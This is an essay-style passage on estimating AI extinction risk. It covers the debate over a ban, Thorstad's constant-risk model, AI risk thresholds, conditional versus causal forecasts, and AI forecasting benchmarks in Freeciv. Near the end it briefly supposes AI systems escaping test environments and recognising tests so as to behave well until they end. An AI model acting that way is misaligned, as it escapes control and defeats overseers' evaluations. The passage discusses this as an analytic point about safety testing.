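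Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence immediately. According to a summary of their book that MacAskill quotes, they call for a treaty to monitor the computing power used for AI, laws against research that makes AI more capable and, if necessary, the destruction of data centres that break the rules. They think nothing less would prevent extinction.

Measures short of a ban can still be worthwhile when p(doom) is high. At 99%, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save almost 800 million lives on average. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a ban over such a programme because they expect the programme to achieve almost nothing. MacAskill notes that someone could put the risk at only 10%, as he does, and still agree with Yudkowsky's policy because they believed that a global moratorium was the only way to lower the risk, although he doesn't know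 anyone who thinks this.

A measure that cut the risk from 60% to 50% would prevent as many expected deaths as one that cut it from 10% to zero. One reader of the post objected that MacAskill's "easier wins" aren't wins at all because they wouldn't bring the risk below 50%, but that is a poor reason to reject them. The objection is better if the easy measures would make people feel safe and reduce support for a ban that would achieve more.

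MacAskill has the opposite worry. He once tried to get funding for AI safety from someone who could have doubled charitable spending on it. The person equated AI safety with stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed by what sounded like a silly idea. MacAskill also fears that people who think only a decades-long ban could save them will give up, or accept a dangerous concentration of power to get one.

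The two sides still agree about a good deal. MacAskill says the option to slow AI development in future would be extremely valuable, and he denies that he opposes government monitoring of computing power. The post's writer, who had accused him of complacency, later said agreement on points like these mattered far more than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher.

### If every century is equally dangerous

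The calculations so far count only people alive now, so the loss is the same whatever the risk. If they also counted future generations, a high risk that continues would make the loss smaller, because those generations would be less likely to exist even if we avoid catastrophe now. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that this can completely cancel out the effect of a higher p(doom).

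He starts with a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. Each century that people survive has the value v. Call the expected value of the whole future V. If people get through this century, they gain v and then face a future just like the one they faced before, which is again worth V. Therefore

V = (1 − r) × (v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.

Surviving this century is worth v + V, which simplifies to v/r. Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk but doesn't affect later centuries. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

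f × r × (v/r) = f × v.

If the risk is the same every century, halving it for this century is worth the same whether it is high or low. At 20% a century, halving the risk raises the chance of surviving this century by ten percentage points, and survival brings an expected five more centuries. At 2%, halving the risk raises the chance by one point, and survival brings an expected 50 centuries. In both cases, the expected gain is half a century of human life. Harris explains that a high risk means humanity's future is probably short, while a low risk leaves little danger to remove.

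If an action lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth a twentieth of a century at a risk of 20%, but half a century at 2%. Cutting the risk by a fixed fraction is also worth less at a higher risk if each century is better than the one before. When value grows by v every century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century at today's value if the risk is 20%, and five centuries if it is 2%.

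These results are a problem for people who believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important because trillions of people might live later. In the simple model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century.

Their usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century would then give us an average of about 1,000 more centuries, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would add about 20 centuries on average. If this century's risk were 2%, cutting it by a tenth would add only about two, so a higher p(doom) makes the action more valuable again.

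The value of cutting the risk depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. With a 20% risk per century until the danger ends and 0.1% afterwards, *High risk, low reward* values the same cut at 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts for ten, and 0.1 if it lasts for fifty. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces that risk every day for a year. The first should do a lot to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has.

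Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented destructive technologies, and later technologies will probably be more powerful. But he sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by preventing other disasters, because he thinks it raises too many separate questions for one paper.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the danger from superintelligence may be over once people survive its arrival, whereas nuclear war could happen in any year that countries have the weapons. The reply suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's survival in the long run. With even a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.1 centuries. That is eleven times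 what the same cut would be worth if the risk never fell.

This reply seems right for anyone who expects a single decisive launch. If every new generation of AI brings its own danger of losing control, Thorstad's constant risk is closer to the truth. Either way, his result doesn't affect the earlier table, since extinction would kill the people alive today however long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

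### Limits that don't mention p(doom)

*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, government agencies commonly set a limit on acceptable risk by weighing the technology's benefits against its possible harm. Developers then have to show that their products stay within that limit.

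Some of these limits are probabilities. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of running a reactor. Engineers can estimate such rates by testing parts and recording how often they fail, but they can't estimate the probability of human extinction that way.

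The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless proposes a similar limit for AI, enforced by independent assessors, and gives the example of less than 1% existential risk per company per month. This makes the probability judgement explicit. The limit is less strict than it may sound, because a company exactly at the limit would run an 11% risk over a year, and five such companies together would run a risk of about 45%.

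If a life is valued at $10 million, allowing a 1% risk for a month makes sense only if that month of AI development is worth at least $100,000 to each American, or if a stricter limit would cause more danger elsewhere, perhaps by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Assessors would also need to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, which existing methods can't reliably do. The AI Futures Project thinks such a limit is probably the best form of regulation, but accepts that it would be difficult to run well.

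AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. They name a capability and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's Astra model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity in September 2026. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

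OpenAI has still released models that cross the threshold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company gave a small group of vetted customers access to another such model. OpenAI said the model had helped find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Capability thresholds have the advantage that sceptics can examine evidence such as these flaws, which they can't do with a 10% chance of extinction.

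Safeguards can be expensive, so companies still have to decide when the danger justifies them. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before staff can use a trained model and another before its release to customers. The company also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and who can use it.

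Whether protections are sufficient depends partly on how likely they are to fail. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The companies' thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so a model could stay below every threshold and still be dangerous in a way nobody had tested for.

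Setting a limit therefore usually involves a judgement of probability, even if it is unstated. A fire inspector can check that a hall holds no more than 300 people without estimating the chance of a fire, but the official who chose 300 must have had some idea of how dangerous a larger crowd would be. The break-even formula can give a rough estimate of the probability implied by a limit on AI. Suppose a government requires safeguards that cost $100 per person and remove half of the danger, but only for models above a certain level. If it values lives at $10 million and has weighed costs against benefits, it must think that the risk of a model killing everyone rises above 1 in 50,000 at that level.

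The official may have had other reasons for choosing that level, such as what tests can detect or what companies will accept, so it matters who sets the limit. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts, participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted several types of threshold for different purposes. Someone setting a limit on hacking ability, for example, has to judge how much damage hackers could do, and past attacks offer some evidence. Setting a limit to prevent AI from taking control requires a judgement much closer to p(doom) itself.

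## Whether the effect of a policy on the risk can be forecast

Replacing p(doom) with the effect of an action requires two forecasts: the risk of catastrophe if someone takes the action, and the risk if nobody does. The analyst who expected a licensing law to lower the risk from 12% to 8% had to estimate both. If nobody can know the total risk, it isn't obvious that anybody can know the difference between two totals. The usual way of asking for such forecasts can also mislead, because the risk in worlds where a policy is adopted can be very different from the risk that would result from adopting it.

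### A pause that seems to make things worse

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a frightening accident will soon warn people that AI is more dangerous than they thought. Governments pause AI development in 80% of the worlds with a warning and in 5% of the worlds without one. If they don't pause, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% after a warning and 5% otherwise. A pause halves either figure. In a thousand such worlds, we would expect the following:

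| | Worlds | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a pause | 160 | 16 |
| Warning, no pause | 40 | 8 |
| No warning, but a pause | 40 | 1 |
| No warning, no pause | 760 | 38 |

A forecaster asked how likely a catastrophe is if governments pause should say 8.5%, because 17 of the 200 worlds with a pause end in catastrophe. For the 800 worlds without a pause, she should say 5.75%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes a pause seem to raise the risk by almost half when it actually halves it. This is because pauses happen mostly in worlds that were already dangerous, much as people in hospital are more likely to die this week than people at home because they were already sicker.

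A causal forecast instead estimates what would happen if someone imposed a pause in all thousand worlds and changed nothing else. There would be 20 catastrophes in the 200 worlds with a warning and 20 in the other 800, for a risk of 4%. With no pause anywhere, the risk would be 8%. The pause therefore lowers the risk by four percentage points, which is the figure decision-makers need. Researchers write P(catastrophe | pause) for the conditional forecast and P(catastrophe | do(pause)) for the causal one. The two would be equal if governments tossed a coin to decide whether to pause, because a pause would then be equally likely however dangerous the world was.

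The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose half of all governments are careful and half are careless. The risk is 4% under careful governments and 12% under careless ones, and a pause has no effect on it. If careful governments pause 60% of the time and careless ones 10%, the risk is about 5% given a pause and 9.5% given no pause, so pausing appears to remove nearly half of the risk.

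A forecaster can avoid both errors by comparing similar worlds. Among worlds that had a warning, the risk is 20% without a pause and 10% with one. To make this comparison, she has to know everything that affects both the decision to pause and the risk. AI forecasters could help, since ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far more than a panel of people could work through. They still couldn't account for secret evidence or facts nobody had thought to list. A government that pauses may have seen something alarming in a company's test results, so a forecaster asked to assume a pause should consider that possibility.

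### What the panel's fivefold difference shows

The LEAP panel's experts put the risk of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid up to 2030 and at 2% if it is slow. These estimates don't show that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the danger, because the question described how capable AI would be in 2030 but not why, and the reason matters a great deal.

Imagine an expert who thinks present methods are equally likely to work or to run into a technical obstacle. If they run into an obstacle, progress is slow and the risk is 1%. If they work, progress is rapid and the risk is 10%, unless governments slow it down. She gives that a 20% chance and thinks it would lower the risk to 7%. Progress is then slow in 60 worlds out of 100, in 50 because of the obstacle and in ten because of governments. The average risk in those 60 worlds is

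(50 × 1% + 10 × 7%) / 60 = 2%.

She would give the panel's two medians while believing that a government slowdown would lower the risk by three percentage points, not eight. A colleague who expects governments to be the main cause of slow progress could give the same two figures but think a government slowdown would be much more effective.

The forecasters wrote that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. This is better evidence here than the ratio, because it is a claim about cause and effect and would apply to a slowdown imposed by law. The panel therefore gives some support to the idea that speed itself is dangerous, but it doesn't show how dangerous, or whether a particular law would slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

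Waiting won't show whether experts forecast an effect correctly, even when the outcome can be measured. The same experts predicted that Americans would report $70 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. The FBI will eventually publish one figure. If progress is rapid and reported losses reach $70 billion, the first forecast will have been right, but nobody will know what the losses would have been if progress had been slow.

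### Asking experts about the same risks with and without precautions

A more direct method is to describe some precautions and ask the same people to estimate the risk with and without them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025, and the results were published in June 2026.

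Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new precautions against AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. In the first scenario, 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In the second, only five did, although none of the 24 fell below 5%. The table gives the average estimates for four of the risks.

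| Kind of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

None of these figures is a p(doom), because a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. A million deaths is one person in 8,000, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The forecasting tournament's global catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, and Saeri and colleagues note that forecasts of its probability by 2030 in such tournaments were between 0.01% and 0.35%. A precaution that halves the chance of a $100 billion loss might reduce the chance of extinction by much less than half, or by much more.

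The fall from 18 risks to five also makes the precautions look more decisive than they are, because a risk that drops from 11% to 9% counts as much as one that drops from 16.6% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes in the definitions could have moved some risks across it.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows which precautions the experts had in mind. The researchers kept the description short to avoid anchoring people on a figure such as a share of GDP, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The wording also assumes that the precautions reduce the risk, since they wouldn't be cost-effective otherwise. On the study's five-point scale of harm, average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. Such a narrow range suggests that many experts made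 a general allowance for greater effort without working out what would help against each risk.

The study is still useful evidence that specialists don't regard these dangers as fixed, but a minister couldn't use it to choose between two laws. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, concludes that risks this large require much stronger mitigation. That conclusion is based on the total risk remaining, but the experts never estimated how much of that risk stronger measures would remove.

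### Looking for events that would change a forecast

Forecasters can also look for earlier events that would help them estimate the risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried this between May 2022 and October 2023 for *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Each then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change that probability considerably. The team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

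The researchers ranked the questions by their value of information, which depends on how much the answer is expected to change a forecast. As with the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration, a question about an event that would greatly change someone's estimate scores poorly if the event is very unlikely. Among questions about events due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and draw an ineffective response. Another good one was whether AI systems would take away many people's money or rights, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The ninefold difference is rough, because only eight people supplied the ratings, often very quickly. Even the best question provided only 6.3% of the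 information that a perfect one would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now lets anyone forecast extinction together with four of these events.

People can use these questions to learn what to watch for, but not to decide what to do. A deadly accident is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten governments into acting, and the change in a forecaster's estimate combines both effects. In the example of the thousand worlds, a warning raises the risk from 6.3% to 12% even though governments usually respond by pausing. By contrast, in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the people most concerned about AI expected to lower their estimates after a series of escalating disasters, mostly because they thought the disasters would make people take the danger seriously.

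A low score is also easy to misread, because a very effective policy can have no value as an indicator if governments adopt it mainly when things look bad. Suppose the pause in the thousand worlds removed two-thirds of the risk instead of half. The risk would then be about 5.7% in the worlds with a pause and 5.75% in the worlds without one, so a forecaster who learned that governments had paused would barely change their estimate. One of the popular questions, about restrictions on computing power, scored only 0.13%, but that doesn't necessarily mean the superforecasters thought restrictions wouldn't work.

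The interviews took a lot of work, and AI systems aren't yet good substitutes. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) took 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket and asked eight language models to propose an intermediate question for each, to be settled within a given month. The researchers then measured how much the market price moved when the intermediate question was answered. Three leading models did only slightly better than a baseline that used random moments, and the others did no better than chance. The researchers also couldn't score any single proposal fairly, because each question gets only one answer and the price might have moved more after the other. They could average over hundreds of markets, but this isn't possible for human extinction because there is no comparable set of cases.

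### Replaying history in a game

Researchers can avoid this problem by using computer games. In Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight, they can save a game and continue it from the same point with and without a single change. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave AI models a written report on a game at turn 60 and asked what would happen later. In some games they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, told the models about the change, and scored their forecasts against what happened.

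AI forecasters needed such a test because, although they had become good at ordinary questions, they did considerably worse on conditional ones in an earlier trial by the same institute. On the edited games, each of the nine models in the main comparison forecast at least a little better on average when told about the change. Lee and colleagues call this part of their work a demonstration because they tried only two changes.

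*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 475 game worlds, eleven models and eleven kinds of change. It also included placebo changes, which should have had almost no effect. In the main setting, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. They were much worse at predicting its size.

The score for predicting an effect's size is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting no effect. If a change adds 10 points to a civilisation's total and a model predicts 25, its error of 15 is 1.5 times the true effect, so it scores −0.5. All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, slightly less accurate than always predicting no effect. The models also revised their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real change. Li and colleagues call the models "competent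 trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators".

Knowing how the game works helped a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 by itself, but +0.13 with software tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds. This is encouraging for forecasting the effects of policies that resemble ones people have tried many times, but there are no past cases of building superintelligence to learn from.

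Skill at ordinary forecasting was also a poor guide to the quality of a model's advice. Of the four models that advised a player on its plans, Kimi K3 made the best ordinary forecasts, but its advice seemed to make the player's results slightly worse. Advice from Sol and Opus seemed to improve the results, though it was not always good. In one game, Opus noticed that the player had mistaken a possible defeat for a certain one, and its advice saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player lost research as a result.

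Rare shocks also led to overconfident forecasts. *ForecastBench-Sim* cites a companion study, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), in which forecasts put the chance of a civilisation's treasury ending below a certain level at only 10%. At the longest horizons, it ended below that level about half the time. An AI catastrophe would also be a sharp break from earlier trends, so a forecaster who does well in normal years may be overconfident about it too.

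Freeciv is far simpler than world politics, and its civilisations follow fixed rules, so success there might not carry over to real policies. There is also little evidence that people would do better. In a small pilot by Lee and colleagues that used ordinary questions, ten people's combined forecasts were about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

### How much of the problem remains

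One way to estimate how much a policy would reduce the risk of extinction is to estimate p(doom) with and without the policy and subtract. But cutting the risk from 10% to 9.9% would save eight million lives on average, and a forecaster whose answers vary from 33% to 66% on different days could not detect a change that small this way.

She can instead estimate what share of the risk the policy would remove and, as in the break-even calculations, multiply it by the risk without the policy. That baseline risk is as uncertain here as it was in those calculations. She can ignore it only when she compares policies that act on the same danger and cost the same. If outside testing would remove 5% of the risk from misaligned AI and a reporting rule would remove 2%, she should prefer the testing whether her p(doom) is 0.1% or 50%.

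The share of the risk that a policy removes is easier to study, because parts of it don't involve extinction. A company can run the same AI system thousands of times in a test environment, with and without a new safeguard, and count how often it escapes. This comparison can show the safeguard's causal effect because the researchers decide which runs have it. Officials could learn something similar about a reporting rule by introducing it at randomly chosen companies first.

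Halving the number of escapes in tests might not halve the risk of extinction, because the most dangerous systems might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A safeguard could then stop nearly all of the ordinary failures but few of the fatal ones. Estimating the risk of extinction from test results therefore relies on judgement that can't be checked against past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to p(doom) for the same reason.

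The effects of some policies are much easier to forecast than those of others. Within weeks, engineers can measure the effects of a safeguard against AI escapes, and hardly anyone thinks such a safeguard would make AI more dangerous. People disagree about whether a long pause or a ban would even reduce the risk, because that depends on what rival countries would do and whether developers would use the time well. Nobody can rerun those decisions, and governments are most likely to make them after a frightening event, when comparisons with calmer times are most misleading. Anyone who proposes a ban therefore has to defend a forecast of its effect that is at least as speculative as their p(doom).
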